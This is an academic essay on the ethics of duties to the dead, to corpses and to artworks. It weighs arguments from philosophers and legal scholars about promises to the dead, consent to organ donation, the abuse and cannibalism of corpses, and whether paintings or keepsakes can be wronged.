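Ott has other objections that do not depend on the timing of harm. Suppose he is the best customer at White's Laundry, and after Mrs White's death he switches to a competitor closer to home. Partly as a result, her business fails. On Pitcher's view he has harmed her, which Ott thinks is implausible. There are also so many dead people, who wanted so many different things, that almost anything we do will go against what some of them wanted. And there is no obvious point at which their wishes stop counting.

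These objections show that we do not owe it to the dead to do everything they wanted. But we do not owe that to the living either, and we can set back someone's interests without wronging her. If Ott had switched laundries while Mrs White was alive, he would have cost her money without breaking any duty to her. He makes a similar point himself when he objects that, on Pitcher's definition of harm, a teacher harms a student by giving a fair but low grade.

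The example of the business is therefore a poor guide to the treatment of corpses. Mrs White's son Jimmy, who inherits her laundry, may be free to sell it however much she would have minded, but it does not follow that a mortuary attendant is free to cut off her ear. While she was alive, she had a claim that others leave her body alone, but no claim that they use her laundry. If her claims extend past her death, we should expect the same difference. The number of the dead would then be much less of a burden, because we would owe most of them only that we leave their graves alone and do not lie about them.

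Perhaps a person can be wronged without being harmed. A neighbour who lets himself into your house, reads your diary and puts it back has wronged you, even if you never find out and are no worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), Partridge thought that we can wrong the dead but cannot harm them. If so, the duty to Zed would not depend on any theory of well-being. But the problem of the subject would remain because, as Heathwood points out, anyone who thinks that a person must exist at the time of a harm may well think the same about wrongs.

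Ott's objection about expiry has some force even against this narrower view. If Zed has a claim about his body, a Bronze Age woman presumably has one about hers, and archaeologists dig up such women and put them in museums. Geoffrey Scarre accepts the implication for reputation. In *Speaking of the Dead* he argues that the real victim of slander after death is the person as they were when alive, and that what we owe the dead does not decline with time.

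Many people feel that a dead person's claim weakens over time, but we can explain this feeling without saying that the Bronze Age woman's own claim has faded. When someone died last week, we usually owe something to the relatives as well, and those duties end when the relatives die. We also know much less about what a Bronze Age woman wanted. If archaeologists found a message in her grave begging strangers not to move her, they would probably feel uneasy about lifting her out.

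Scarre (2021), in *Do We Have Moral Duties to Past People?*, also distinguishes two sources of duties to the dead. "Original" duties come from the general duty to treat persons as ends in themselves, and plausibly include keeping promises to the dead and carrying out their wills. "Inherited" duties come from forebears who committed injustices such as enslavement or the theft of land. If a museum holds bones that its founders stole from a cemetery, the present curators might have both an inherited duty to put the theft right and an original duty concerning how they treat the bones now.

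### The poem at the funeral

Promises are the hardest case for those who deny that we owe the dead anything. Ott discusses Jeremy Wisnewski's example in which Susie promises Jane that she will read a poem at Jane's funeral. If we have no duties to the dead, it seems that Susie doesn't have to keep her promise. Ott accepts that she has no obligation to read the poem, though he thinks it would be nice of her to do so.

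Ott compares Susie's promise to Jane with one he makes to Ahmed, who is going away and wants someone to mow his lawn over the summer. When Ahmed sells the house in June, Ott no longer has to mow the lawn, because Ahmed no longer has an interest in it. Jane, being dead, no longer has an interest in anything, so Ott thinks her death cancels Susie's obligation in the same way.

The two cases differ because Ahmed, if you rang him in Hawaii, would tell you not to bother about the lawn, whereas Jane never stopped wanting the poem, and her death is the event she was planning for. If Ott were right, nobody could make a binding promise to someone about that person's own funeral, since the promise would always lapse before it fell due. Susie could give Jane some comfort by promising, but if Susie understood Ott's theory, her promise would be close to a lie.

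Richard Brandt's example of his son, which Heathwood discusses, is a better challenge. At six, the boy wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to when the day comes, nobody thinks we should count his earlier wish. Perhaps wishes count only while somebody still has them, in which case the wishes of the dead never count.

Derek Parfit replied that only some desires are conditional on our still having them later. You may want to go for a walk this evening only if you still feel like it then, but a desire to be cremated isn't conditional in this way. Heathwood doubts that this distinction is enough, because the boy might have insisted that he wanted the ride at fifty whether or not he still wanted it then, and we would ignore that earlier wish anyway.

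We would set aside the boy's wish, but that may be because the man of fifty is there to decide how to spend his own birthday, and his decision replaces the boy's. When Jane dies, nobody takes over her authority to decide, so no later decision replaces her wish. This does not prove that her wish still counts, but it explains why we can set aside the boy's wish without setting aside hers.

### Is the corpse the person?

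Luper (2018), in *The moral standing of the dead*, argues that the dead have moral standing because their interests can still be advanced or set back, so some things that happen after people die are good or bad for them. Luper is responding to a comparison that many sceptics would endorse, between the dead and bags of sand, armchairs and boulders. According to the sceptical argument, we could have duties to the dead only if things could be good or bad for them, and we owe them nothing because nothing can be.

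If Luper is right, people who have died are very different from bags of sand. But this has no bearing on corpses unless people continue to exist as corpses. The interests at issue belonged to the living person, and the corpse may have no more interest in its future than sand does.

Most philosophers who discuss harm after death assume that the person no longer exists. Fred Feldman, who disagrees, named this assumption the "termination thesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main arguments on each side. Those who reject the thesis can say that you are an animal, and that an animal continues to exist as long as enough of its parts stay in much the same order. On this view, Lenin, who died in 1924, still exists and is in Red Square. Those who accept the thesis reply that a person must have some mental life, or that an organism must be alive. Münch and colleagues add that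 a living body constantly maintains itself through complex chemical activity, which stops at death, and the body then begins to decay.

Ordinary language is not much help in deciding whether a dead person is the same thing as their corpse. People say "We will bury Aunt Mary tomorrow", as if she were in the coffin, but they also say that Socrates is a dead person, even though his corpse disappeared long ago.

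In *Are there dead persons?* (2020), Stokes starts from Marya Schechtman's theory of personal identity, in which a person is a single focus of our practical and ethical judgments. The theory counts infants and patients in a permanent vegetative state as persons. Stokes argues that it must therefore count the dead as persons too, and that this is a point in its favour because our practices treat the dead as moral patients.

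This may be a good argument about what we mean by "person", but it is less useful for deciding what we owe to anyone. If the dead are persons partly because we treat them as moral patients, we cannot justify that treatment by saying that they are persons. Ott would say that these practices are mistaken. The argument also doesn't show that a dead person is a corpse, since people still honour Socrates although there is no body to honour.

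The dispute over whether a person ends at death does affect how we should classify the duty. If a person ends at death, a duty owed to Hector about his body is indirect, since Hector and the body are different things. If Hector still exists as a corpse, the duty is direct, because the corpse is the same individual who begged Achilles for a burial. We could then owe something to a corpse because of its past, without supposing that every object has intrinsic value.

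But even if the corpse is Hector, it has lost everything that made it possible to help or hurt him, and a thing can lose its moral standing while it continues to exist. Münch and colleagues observe that calling a corpse a member of the human species only describes it, and that deriving a duty from that description takes a further argument. Anyone who says the corpse still has a claim because Hector once wanted something is relying on Pitcher's idea that what a man wanted while alive can bind people after his death.

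The alternative would also make Susie's duty depend on the state of the body. Suppose she made the same promise to Jane and to a sailor who died in a ship fire that left no remains. It would be strange if she were free to forget the sailor's poem but had to read Jane's, merely because Jane's body was in good condition. Whatever we owe to people who have died, we seem to owe it whether or not there is a corpse. This is some reason to think that the duty is to the person as he or she was, even when it is a duty about a corpse.

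### Who can give permission?

The rules about consent also suggest that duties about a corpse are owed to the person who died. Being able to release someone from a duty is usually a sign that the duty is owed to you. A woman who leaves her body to a medical school allows students to cut it up, which would otherwise be outrageous. If the duty not to do so were owed to the body, it is unclear how her consent could release the students from it. If it were owed only to her husband, they would need his consent instead of hers.

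*Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* (Hol, 2025) describes Norway's transplant law, which gives the most weight to the wishes of the person who died. If she consented while alive, her family cannot stop surgeons from taking her organs. If she is known to have objected, her family cannot permit it. The family's refusal counts only when nobody knows what she wanted. If surgeons cannot find any family in such a case, they must leave the organs alone, because relatives who turned up later might be distressed. This last rule protects the relatives for their own sake, but the others treat the decision as hers.

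Dees (2019) gives an example of what these rules forbid. Antonio has told his family all his life that he does not want to donate his organs and wants to be buried with his body intact. His wife Claire strongly disagrees. When he dies, she authorises the doctors to take the organs, reasoning that he no longer has any interests and that the organs can save other people. If the duty to leave his body alone were owed only to Claire, she could waive it, and no one could object on Antonio's behalf. Yet even people who think Claire did the right thing may feel that she overrode him. They can say that he had a claim but that the patients' lives mattered more.

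Hol would go further than Claire. He argues that hospitals should routinely take usable organs from the dead, whatever the dead wanted. One of his premises is that a corpse is a mere thing, with only extrinsic value. That doesn't show that Antonio has no claim, since a landlord can have a claim about a kitchen, which is also a mere thing. Hol also needs his other premise, taken from Epicurus, that nothing we do now can matter to Antonio.

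Someone who accepts that claim can explain the rules differently. Münch and colleagues mention the suggestion that we respect the wishes of the dead for the benefit of the living, who want their own wishes respected one day. This explains why hospitals should have a rule about consent, but it is less convincing when a surgeon secretly ignores a refusal, knowing that nobody will ever find out. No living person loses confidence in the rule, yet the surgeon still seems to have wronged the patient. A sceptic can answer that this feeling is only a habit we formed by following a useful rule. Consent is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the dead person holds the claim.

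### When permission is not enough

Münch and colleagues repeat Charles Foster's example of a man who gives his body to a medical school, where a student cuts off an ear and takes it home to use as an ashtray. The man consented only to his body being used to train doctors, which explains why dissecting him was permissible and making the ashtray was not.

But suppose the man, sane and sober, had signed a form offering his ear to any student who needed an ashtray, and had meant it. Many people would still think that the student should leave the ear alone. They would also think that a man's friends shouldn't use his corpse for target practice or sex, even if he had invited them to. If the only duty were owed to the dead man, his permission should remove it.

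One possible explanation is that he cannot waive every claim he has. Barbara Baum Levenbook, whose view Heathwood describes, holds that degradation is bad for a person in itself. Her evidence is the case of a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. Levenbook argues that sexually abusing a corpse likewise degrades the person whose corpse it is. If the badness does not depend on what the person wanted, consent may not remove it.

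However, this explanation needs more than Levenbook's claim about harm, because people can often consent to what is bad for them. A boxer who agrees to a fight may suffer brain damage, but an opponent who hits him within the rules has not wronged him. So the explanation requires both that the ashtray is bad for the dead man and that he had no power to permit it. The case of the woman in the coma does not support the second claim, because she permitted nothing.

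It may be simpler to suppose that the student has other duties. He might owe it to the man's children not to flick ash into their father's ear, and their father could not release him from that duty. Or the act might be wrong because it expresses contempt, even if it wrongs nobody in particular. Since one act can break several duties, the man's consent could remove the duty owed to him and leave the others in place.

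People who believe in duties to corpses can say that any duties left after a donor consents are owed to the corpse, which never agreed to anything. But because the corpse didn't agree to dissection either, they would also have to say that students who dissect a willing donor act against a claim the corpse has, though the needs of medicine outweigh it. Hardly anyone thinks of dissection this way. Many medical schools hold services for the people whose bodies their students have used, and thank the donors for a decision they made while alive.

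A theory based on wishes also cannot explain why the hospital should treat Baby Mary's corpse with care, since she never wanted anything. Levenbook's theory might, if it is possible to degrade someone who never had a mental life.

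## What is wrong with abusing a corpse that nobody mourns?

Baby Mary had no wishes about her body, but she had parents. We can change the case of the student's ashtray so that the donor has neither wishes nor mourners. Münch and colleagues suppose that he lived a lonely life and that hardly anyone remembers him, and they think most people would still condemn the student. Suppose also that he signed the donation form only because a nurse put it in front of him, that he never cared what became of his body, and that the student keeps the ashtray at home, where nobody else will see it.

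Real cases can come close to this. In *Dead Bodies as Quasi-Persons*, Leshem (2024) describes Jock Adams, who died in Washington in 2018 after two decades in shelters, jails and prisons. His brother could not afford a burial, so the city cremated him at public expense. If he had died five miles further north, in Maryland, the state's anatomy board would probably have given his body to a medical school under an 1882 law still in force. Nearly every American state once passed such a law. Supporters of these laws argued that dissecting the bodies of isolated people upsets few relatives and may save many patients. Leshem observes that if Adams had left an old coat behind, nobody would mind the state putting it to good use. If his body was also just a thing he left behind, it is hard to say why anyone should mind what happens to it.

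Abusing a corpse that nobody mourns may be wrong partly because it wrongs living people. In the nineteenth century, grave robbers supplied medical schools from pauper and Black cemeteries, and a practice like that insults living poor and Black people. But a student who secretly takes one ear from a corpse, without caring whose it is, is not singling out any group.

### Dignity in the body itself

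Foster thinks the ashtray is wrong because it violates human dignity. In *Dignity and the use of body parts*, Foster (2012) defines dignity as human thriving and asks how an act affects the thriving of everyone involved. In our version of the case, however, the student is almost the only person left to consider. Doing such things may make his life worse, but that hardly seems to be the main objection to the ashtray.

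People more often mean that the corpse has dignity of its own. According to The New Atlantis' *Custodians of the Body*, a dead body "retains something like the dignity that it possessed when it was alive". Münch and colleagues ask where this dignity could come from. If people have dignity because God made human beings in his image, a corpse would have to count as a human being to have it too. If people have dignity because they can reason and choose freely, a corpse, which can do neither, would have to inherit its dignity from the person. Münch and colleagues object that a pathologist should not have to settle questions about resurrection or personal identity to know how to treat a body, though they do not claim to refute these ideas.

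That is a reason to want a different theory, but it does not show that this one is false. A more basic difficulty is explaining why a corpse would inherit a person's dignity when a king's corpse does not inherit his authority to sign laws.

Leshem argues that American judges and legislators treat corpses as "quasi-persons", which rank above venerated objects and below living people, somewhere near living animals. Leshem calls one reading of this realist: the corpse itself has a few interests, mainly in dignified treatment. On the fictionalist reading, the interests belong to the person who died, and the law only treats the corpse as if it had them. In 1936 an Arkansas court attributed rights to a dead body itself because it had once been a human being's body. Leshem points out that the person who died could be the reason for a duty even if the duty is owed to the body. If the court was right,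 we have a direct duty to the corpse that rests on extrinsic value.

Leshem supports this reading by noting that a person's consent does not remove every protection. Most states require researchers to bury a donated body decently when they have finished with it, even if the donor asked them not to. But a council may also forbid a man to demolish his own historic house, which does not show that the house has a claim against him. Other courts and statutes refer to the person who died, not the body, and Leshem accepts that the law leaves the matter open. These rules are good evidence that many people think corpses matter, but much weaker evidence about who is owed the duty.

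### If a corpse is a thing, may we eat it?

Someone who denies that corpses have dignity might conclude that we may do anything we like with them. Shahiefisally (2025), in *Fit for Consumption*, an article in the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, draws nearly that conclusion from Kant. The article defends only "Pure Cannibalism", which involves no murder or other crime. Its Kantian argument runs roughly as follows:

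1. What makes human beings persons is their capacity for morality, which requires reason and freedom.
2. Death destroys this capacity.
3. So a corpse is a thing, and nobody owes it anything.
4. People may use things for their own purposes, as Kant allowed them to kill animals painlessly for food.
5. So people may eat corpses.

Shahiefisally argues that this does not make it permissible to eat babies or people in comas, because Kant counted every living human being as a person, including those who cannot yet reason or no longer can. The cannibal must not have caused the death. He also must not have paid for the flesh, because Kant thought that people who sell parts of their bodies treat themselves as mere means. But he may eat a leg that surgeons had to amputate. Shahiefisally concludes that, for a Kantian, eating a corpse under these conditions is more moral than eating meat from a factory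 farm.

Kant thought that a person's good name survives death, which suggests that the dead still have some claim on us. Shahiefisally replies that Kant contradicted himself here, and that eating a man's body does not damage his reputation anyway.

The argument is fairly convincing as far as the third step, but Kant did not think we may use things however we like. A Kantian could say that a student who stubs out cigarettes in a human ear violates a duty to himself, just as a vandal who smashes crystals does. The philosopher Michael Rosen similarly holds that people who treat the dead with dignity honour the humanity in their own person.

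Liosi (2018), in *Our Duty to the Dead*, rejects Rosen's view because duties to oneself are not duties to the dead. That is true, but it counts against Rosen only if we already know that the duty is owed to the dead. On Liosi's own Kantian account, the dignity belongs to the people who do their duty, and relatives, friends and the local authority have a duty only to bury or cremate the body. If the medical school cremated everything except the ear, this account would give us little reason to criticise the student.

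### The corpse as a symbol

Throwing stones through a synagogue's window is much worse than throwing them through a tool shed's, even if the glass costs the same. Münch and colleagues use this comparison to explain how someone can show disrespect through an object. They think a corpse symbolises both the person who died and human dignity in general. When Cicero's killers displayed parts of his body in the Roman Forum, they were humiliating Cicero himself.

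Feinberg took a similar view in *The Mistreatment of Dead Bodies* (1985), where he called the corpse a natural symbol of the living person. He thought it right to care about such symbols, but sentimental to protect a symbol of humanity at the expense of actual human beings. If surgeons let a patient die rather than take a kidney from a corpse, out of respect for humanity, they put the symbol ahead of the people it stands for.

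This explains why a surgeon may take a kidney but the student may not take an ear. The student only wants an ashtray and could use a saucer instead, so even a fairly weak reason against taking the ear is enough to make it wrong.

It is less clear what makes the ear a symbol. If the student had made his ashtray from an exact clay copy, it would be in poor taste but not much worse. The real ear matters because it was part of a man, which makes it more like a relic than a flag, since any cloth with the right pattern can be a flag. But appearance seems to matter too. Leshem reports that American states hardly restrict what people do with cremated remains once the pieces are too small to look human, which some states define as an eighth of an inch or less. Leshem explains this as deference to the dead and their families on a point people disagree about. Still, it would be odd for a corpse to lose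 a claim against us because someone ground the remains more finely, and less odd for powder to be a weaker symbol of a human being.

The ashtray also differs from the synagogue window in that nobody is attached to this man's body. If the ear stands for humanity, we could say the student wrongs every human being, but it would be strange for someone on the other side of the world to demand an apology. It seems more natural to say he fails to respect something important without wronging anyone in particular.

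The student also acts in private. Feinberg's "offence principle" allows the law to prohibit seriously offensive conduct, but, as Shahiefisally notes, he conceded that it does not justify punishing people who mistreat corpses in their own homes. An act can still be wrong even if the law should not punish it. But if nobody else will ever see the ashtray, the disrespect has to lie in what the student thinks and does.

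### The handler's attitude

Münch and colleagues centre their theory on attitudes. They define an attitude as an evaluative stance that a person takes towards something in the light of her experience and the norms she accepts. For example, a woman who learns that a salesman hid the faults in her second-hand car may come to distrust salesmen, because she thinks sellers should be honest. On their account, a person treats a corpse with dignity if and only if her attitude towards it rests on adequate grounds and adequately guides her behaviour.

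An attitude guides a person's behaviour adequately if it helps to explain what she does and her conduct fits it. Conduct includes how she acts, so a pathologist could carry out every step of an autopsy correctly and still be too rough or hasty. Someone who claims to respect the dead might not meet this standard because she is lying, because she doesn't know what respect requires, or because she is having a bad day.

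The grounds for an attitude are adequate if other people can understand them and approve of them in practice. Münch and colleagues imagine a pathologist who handles a body gently because she believes in bodily resurrection. An atheist police officer in the room may think her belief absurd, but he can see why it makes her careful and approve of the care. Compassion or a sense of professional duty would also be adequate grounds. Seeing the corpse merely as a way to make money or advance a career would not be adequate, because the relatives and uninvolved onlookers would not approve.

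This account can distinguish an autopsy from desecration even when the cut is the same. Suppose a pathologist removes an ear to examine a wound that may show how a man died, then sews it neatly back on. The student makes the same cut because he thinks an ear would make an amusing ashtray. Leshem points out that consent often separates lawful cutting from criminal cutting. But consent cannot be the whole explanation, since American law permits some autopsies that the dead person or the family opposed. The pathologist's reasons and her care explain why her cut is acceptable without anyone's permission.

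The account also fits what people who handle corpses say about their work. *The dignity of the human corpse in forensic medicine* (Schwarz, Münch and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey that 97 physicians and 12 autopsy assistants at German institutes of forensic medicine completed in autumn 2019. All the assistants and about 85% of the physicians said the dignity of the dead should play a role in daily autopsy work, though nine of the 26 head physicians disagreed. Just over half of the respondents (56) said some of their working conditions interfered with dignified handling. They complained about dirty rooms, time pressure and spectators who came for a thrill. Some objected to colleagues or undertakers who let a corpse's head bang against the table. Only a few thought a proper autopsy was undignified in itself, although 17 would refuse one for a relative if they could.

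This was a small pilot study. The researchers do not know how many people received the questionnaire, and those who care about dignity were probably more likely to answer it. But the complaints suggest that manner matters a great deal to the people who do this work. They also suggest that attitude is not all that matters, since a pathologist who has to store bodies in a filthy room may respect them as much as anyone does, but she still thinks something is wrong.

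Kass (1985), in *Thinking about the Body*, describes a harder case for the theory. Medical students dissecting corpses wanted to respect them, but the most troubled felt that this was impossible. They thought they were doing something fundamentally disrespectful, though in a good cause. Kass adds that such feelings are unreasonable on the scientific view of the body that medical students learn. Perhaps the students just found it hard to forget what cutting up a person usually means. But their unease suggests that an act can be disrespectful even when the person doing it means to be respectful.

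The theory also seems too strict about motives. A surgeon who operates well but only for the money has not mistreated her patient, so it is hard to see why a pathologist who works gently while thinking about her promotion would be mistreating a corpse.

Now suppose the student had admired the dead man and thought he was honouring him by using his ear as an ashtray every evening. His attitude is respectful, but what he does still seems wrong. Münch and colleagues can reply that other people would not approve of his grounds, but we would then need to know why. If people think the ear deserves better, Münch and colleagues have to explain why it does, since nobody minds if a cook feels contempt for a cabbage. The student's feelings are admirable, so they cannot be the explanation. People may disapprove simply because this is not how they honour their dead.

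### What people do with their dead

Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, starts from such practices. She argues that philosophers are wrong to look to our interests or rights to explain why we do not eat one another. People do not eat their dead, even those killed by lightning whose flesh would be excellent meat. Most of us would be distressed to think of being eaten after death, but Diamond thinks this is because of what it is to eat a dead person, so the distress cannot explain what is wrong with doing so.

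On Diamond's view, practices such as not eating the dead, holding funerals and giving people names give us our idea of a human being. In Dickens's *Hard Times*, Gradgrind calls a child "Girl number twenty". Diamond says that in depriving her of a name, he fails to treat her as the kind of being one names. This is different from cheating her of an inheritance, in which she has an interest. Similarly, the student treats as household equipment something that people do not regard as equipment.

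This gives us a reply to Shahiefisally. Even if a corpse has no rights and is a thing in Kant's sense, it does not follow that it is something to eat. Diamond does not infer that we owe anything to the corpse, since she denies that the practice of not eating the dead rests on anyone's interests. She even doubts that "morally wrong" is the right phrase for breaking the practice, because the phrase is "in the wrong dimension" rather than too weak.

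People can learn bad ideas from their practices too. Diamond raises this objection herself, noting that children in a slave society learn what slaves and masters are by living among them. She says she does not think it works quite that way, and that at this point she is not trying to justify anything. So her account may explain why the ashtray shocks us without showing that the student acted wrongly. But slavery has victims who can complain about it, whereas respect for the dead usually places very little burden on the living. When the burden is greater, as it is when patients need organs, Feinberg's limit applies.

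Others appeal to relationships with the dead rather than to a general practice. In *Why should we mourn the dead?*, Cook reports the philosopher Luís Cordeiro-Rodrigues's view that we owe the dead mourning rituals because the highest good is to relate well to others. On this view, mourners show good will by helping to fulfil goals the dead once had, and find ways to stay connected with them. This explains family funerals better than it explains what is wrong with the ashtray, because our donor left no wishes about his body and nobody wanted to stay connected with him.

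### Burning fathers and eating them

Funeral customs differ so much that they may seem to undermine all these accounts. The Greek historian Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what he would have to pay them to burn the bodies instead, and they cried out in horror.

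But the Greeks and the Callatiae agreed that they should honour their fathers and disagreed only about how, just as people greet a guest with a bow in one country and a handshake in another. Münch and colleagues draw this lesson from funeral customs. Torture violates a living person's dignity whatever anyone means by it, but whether burning a corpse honours or insults the dead depends largely on what people take it to mean. Customs also change within a country. Leshem notes that in the last two decades a growing number of American states have legalised new ways of disposing of bodies and allowed people to share a grave with their pets.

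This also affects the argument about cannibalism. Shahiefisally reports that the philosopher Lu condemned cannibalism as a violation of our duty to respect the dead, and that critics found this unfair to cultures that practise it as a ritual. The critics have a point, but even if the Callatiae may eat their fathers because that is how they honour them, it doesn't follow that someone may eat a stranger out of curiosity.

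A society that did not honour its dead at all would be a harder test. Shahiefisally invents two towns to challenge the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who once argued that the dead keep their rights because they remain present in the lives of the living. People in Dunwich hold daily ceremonies for the dead and execute anyone who desecrates a corpse. People in Redhook think corpses deserve no reverence and defile them. On Kramer's early view, the dead would have rights in Dunwich but not in Redhook. The example also challenges the accounts based on symbols, attitudes and practices, because nobody in Redhook would object to the ashtray.

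It matters why the people of Redhook defile corpses. People don't bother to defile things that mean nothing to them, such as an old coat. If they do it to show contempt for the dead, then a corpse still stands for a person in Redhook, and we can criticise them for the contempt. If they have no feelings about corpses and use them as they would use driftwood, it is much less obvious that an ashtray made from an ear would be wrong there. We might still think they were missing something, as we might think of people who never named their children.

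A believer in direct duties can say that both groups wrong the bodies. This has the advantage of making the duty independent of what people think. But he also has to explain how a corpse could have a claim to be burned in Greece and eaten among the Callatiae. If the claim is only to whatever people nearby regard as an honour, it still depends on their customs.

### An ear from a living man

We can test whether the intuition about the ashtray concerns a duty to the corpse by considering a case without one. Suppose a surgeon cuts off a living patient's ear because of a tumour. The patient does not care what happens to the ear, and the student takes it from the hospital's waste and makes the same ashtray out of it. Many people would dislike this almost as much. Diamond observes that we do not eat our amputated limbs either, and Shahiefisally's permission to eat the amputated leg is no easier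 to accept than the permission to eat the dead.

In this case there is no corpse to wrong, and the patient has no complaint. Unless we owe something to the ear itself, which hardly anyone believes, the student has not broken a direct duty. If using the donor's ear as an ashtray is wrong for the same reason as using the patient's, the donor's case gives us no reason to believe in direct duties to corpses.

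The case of the donor's ear probably does feel worse, because we pity a man who died alone and had nobody come for him. Someone might reply that the difference is what the student owes to the corpse, but our pity is for the man. If it shows that the student wronged anyone, it shows that he wronged the man as he was while alive.

An undirected duty not to treat human remains with contempt is therefore enough to explain the intuition. Those who doubt that there are undirected duties can say, with Kant and Rosen, that the student owes it to himself to behave better. Neither view makes the offence trivial. If the student came to regret what he did, he could take the ear back to the medical school and ask them to cremate it with the rest of the body. He might feel ashamed for years, even though he had not wronged the ear.

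## Do we owe anything to artworks, monuments and keepsakes?

In 1975 a man walked into the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam and slashed Rembrandt's *Night Watch* with a bread knife. He wronged the museum, and perhaps everyone who hoped to see the picture. Some people would say he also wronged the painting, although they might find it absurd to say that someone had wronged an ear.

People value artefacts for different reasons. A painting like the *Night Watch* matters mainly because of what it is and who made it. A monument matters because of what it means to a people, and a keepsake because of what it means to one person. If we can wrong any of these things, a great painting seems the most likely, since its value seems to depend least on anyone's attachment to it.

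### Do works of art have rights?

If artworks have rights, we presumably owe them direct duties. Philosophers have argued over the question since the 1970s, when the *Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism* published Tormey's *Aesthetic rights* (1973) and David Goldblatt's *Do Works of Art Have Rights?* (1976). Moore (1998), in *Moral Rights of Art*, points out that the question is more complicated than it sounds. Such rights might protect works against destruction, alteration, false attribution or unsuitable display, and people who believe in them can disagree about who or what holds them.

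In law, the right to have an artwork preserved usually belongs to the artist. Under American federal law, a painter or sculptor can often stop the owner of a work from mutilating it, and can sometimes prevent its destruction if it has "recognized stature". Artists can waive these rights in writing. In 2018 a judge in New York ordered a property developer to pay $6.75 million to 21 artists for whitewashing their graffiti at a site called 5Pointz. Lee (2012) argues that such laws rest on a moral duty to respect the creative excellence of artworks. That may be why people want the laws, but we can respect the excellence of a painting, as we respect the excellence of a chess game, without owing the painting anything.

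People talk as if we could wrong artworks, but this doesn't show that we can. They say that a clumsy translator did an injustice to a novel, or that a singer didn't do justice to a song. They also say that a blurred photograph doesn't do justice to a view, without meaning that the photographer wronged the hills in it.

Cases of permission are better evidence that we owe these duties to people rather than to the artworks themselves. In 1953 the young artist Robert Rauschenberg asked Willem de Kooning, who was already famous, for a drawing to erase. De Kooning agreed, and chose one he would miss. Rauschenberg would have wronged de Kooning by erasing it without permission, but with permission he seems to have wronged nobody. If the drawing had a right to survive, de Kooning could hardly have waived that right for it, just as a father may not let a stranger injure his child for an experiment.

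An artist's permission to destroy a work does not always make it right to destroy it. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, and Brod published them instead. Many people think Brod was right and that burning *The Trial* would have been wrong even though Kafka had asked for it. If they are right, either Kafka was not the only person who mattered or Brod had a duty, owed to no one in particular, to save great books. It doesn't follow that Brod owed anything to the paper or to the novel, because the loss to future readers could explain why burning it would have been wrong.

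### Stang and the Cinemaniacs

Someone who believes we have direct duties to artworks could drop the claim that artworks have rights and say only that great art is valuable for its own sake. Stang (2012), in *Artworks are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake*, denies that being good art gives a work this kind of value. He defends a popular theory that a work's artistic value consists in the value of the experiences it offers to people who understand it. These must be experiences of the work itself, so a pill that made you seem to hear Mahler's Sixth Symphony would not be a great work of art, however much you enjoyed the experience.

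Many defenders of this theory add that the symphony is still valuable for its own sake, because nobody could have the experience without it. Stang replies that an essential part of something valuable need not be valuable for its own sake. A dramatic rest may be essential to a Beethoven sonata, but nobody values a moment of silence for its own sake. Similarly, if a work has artistic value because it contributes to a valuable experience, its artistic value is not final.

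To support the theory, Stang imagines film lovers called the Cinemaniacs, who insist on watching the print that the film's original editor physically put together. They think anyone who has seen only a perfect copy at a local cinema has missed most of the film's artistic value. Stang finds this irrational, and he thinks people make the same mistake when they say an original painting has artistic value that an indistinguishable copy would lack.

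Gentry (2022), in *Artworks are Valuable for Their Own Sake*, answers that originality can matter for some kinds of art but not others, just as birds need feathers to fly but insects do not. The Pergamon Altar may be better art for being the original, even if a print of a film is not. This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality. Gentry also argues that Stang begs the question by separating a work from the experience of it, since the value of the experience may be part of what the work is. This is less convincing, because even if we defined aspirin to include the relief it brings, we would still take it for the relief.

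Neither view directly settles whether we have duties to artworks. Stang allows that every artwork might be valuable for its own sake for a reason other than its artistic value, such as its history. But if he is right about artistic value, it is natural to think that our duty to preserve a painting is owed to the people who could enjoy it. On Gentry's view, an artwork is valuable as a whole whose parts belong together, much as the wood of a tree belongs to the tree. But Gentry says that not all value of this sort is moral value. So even if a painting is valuable for its own sake, we need a further argument to show that we owe it anything.

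### Duties of love

Cross (2017) argues in *Obligations to Artworks as Duties of Love* that we can have obligations to artworks, although he thinks they have no moral rights. In his view, people incur obligations by loving something, whether a person or a work of art.

Suppose a cellist who has loved Bach's suites since childhood agrees to record a chopped-up version for a chain of hotels to play in their lifts. The hotel guests like it, and she needs the money. She may still feel that she has betrayed the music. Cross can say she is right and explain why a session musician who never cared for Bach has no such reason to feel guilty.

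If Cross is right, our relation to a thing that feels nothing can give us a direct duty to it. Artworks would then have moral standing, though only people who love a work would owe it anything on this ground. The man who slashed the *Night Watch* in the Rijksmuseum presumably didn't love it, so he broke no duty of love. Cross can still criticise him, because Cross accepts that we have obligations about artworks to artists, audiences and owners. But the man would have had no direct duty to the painting on this ground, even though this is the case in which people are most inclined to say that someone wronged a painting.

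The argument is also hard to limit to art. If a man lets a car he has loved for thirty years rust in a field, he may feel that he has let it down, but hardly anyone would say that he had wronged it. Cross could accept that he did wrong it, or explain why loving a car differs from loving a cello suite. Beauty might be the difference, but then it would be odd if the suite's beauty gave other people no duty to it at all.

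Perhaps the cellist owes it to herself not to make the recording. In *Aesthetic Commitments and Aesthetic Obligations*, Cross argues that people can give aesthetic concerns the weight of obligations by committing to them, as when someone resolves to finish a novel or to stay true to a punk style. A reader can release herself from a resolution to finish a novel, since she doesn't owe it to the novel to finish. The cellist's case is not quite the same, because she can't stop loving Bach just by deciding to. But she may be ashamed because she acted against what she cares about most, and this explanation doesn't require that she wronged the suites.

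### The eraser and the last umbrella

Love of an object is easiest to understand when the object is a keepsake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen kept the same eraser throughout his academic career. He wrote that he would hate to lose it even if he could replace it with another of the same off-round shape and dingy colour. The eraser fails the duplicate test because Cohen cared about its history. People often call such things irreplaceable, as they do the people they love, and this can make it seem that being irreplaceable gives a thing some of the standing a person has.

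Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, counts an object as irreplaceable in a way that matters if and only if every plausible substitute would fail to be valuable in the same way. A unique history isn't enough, because every object has one, including an umbrella we would happily swap for another.

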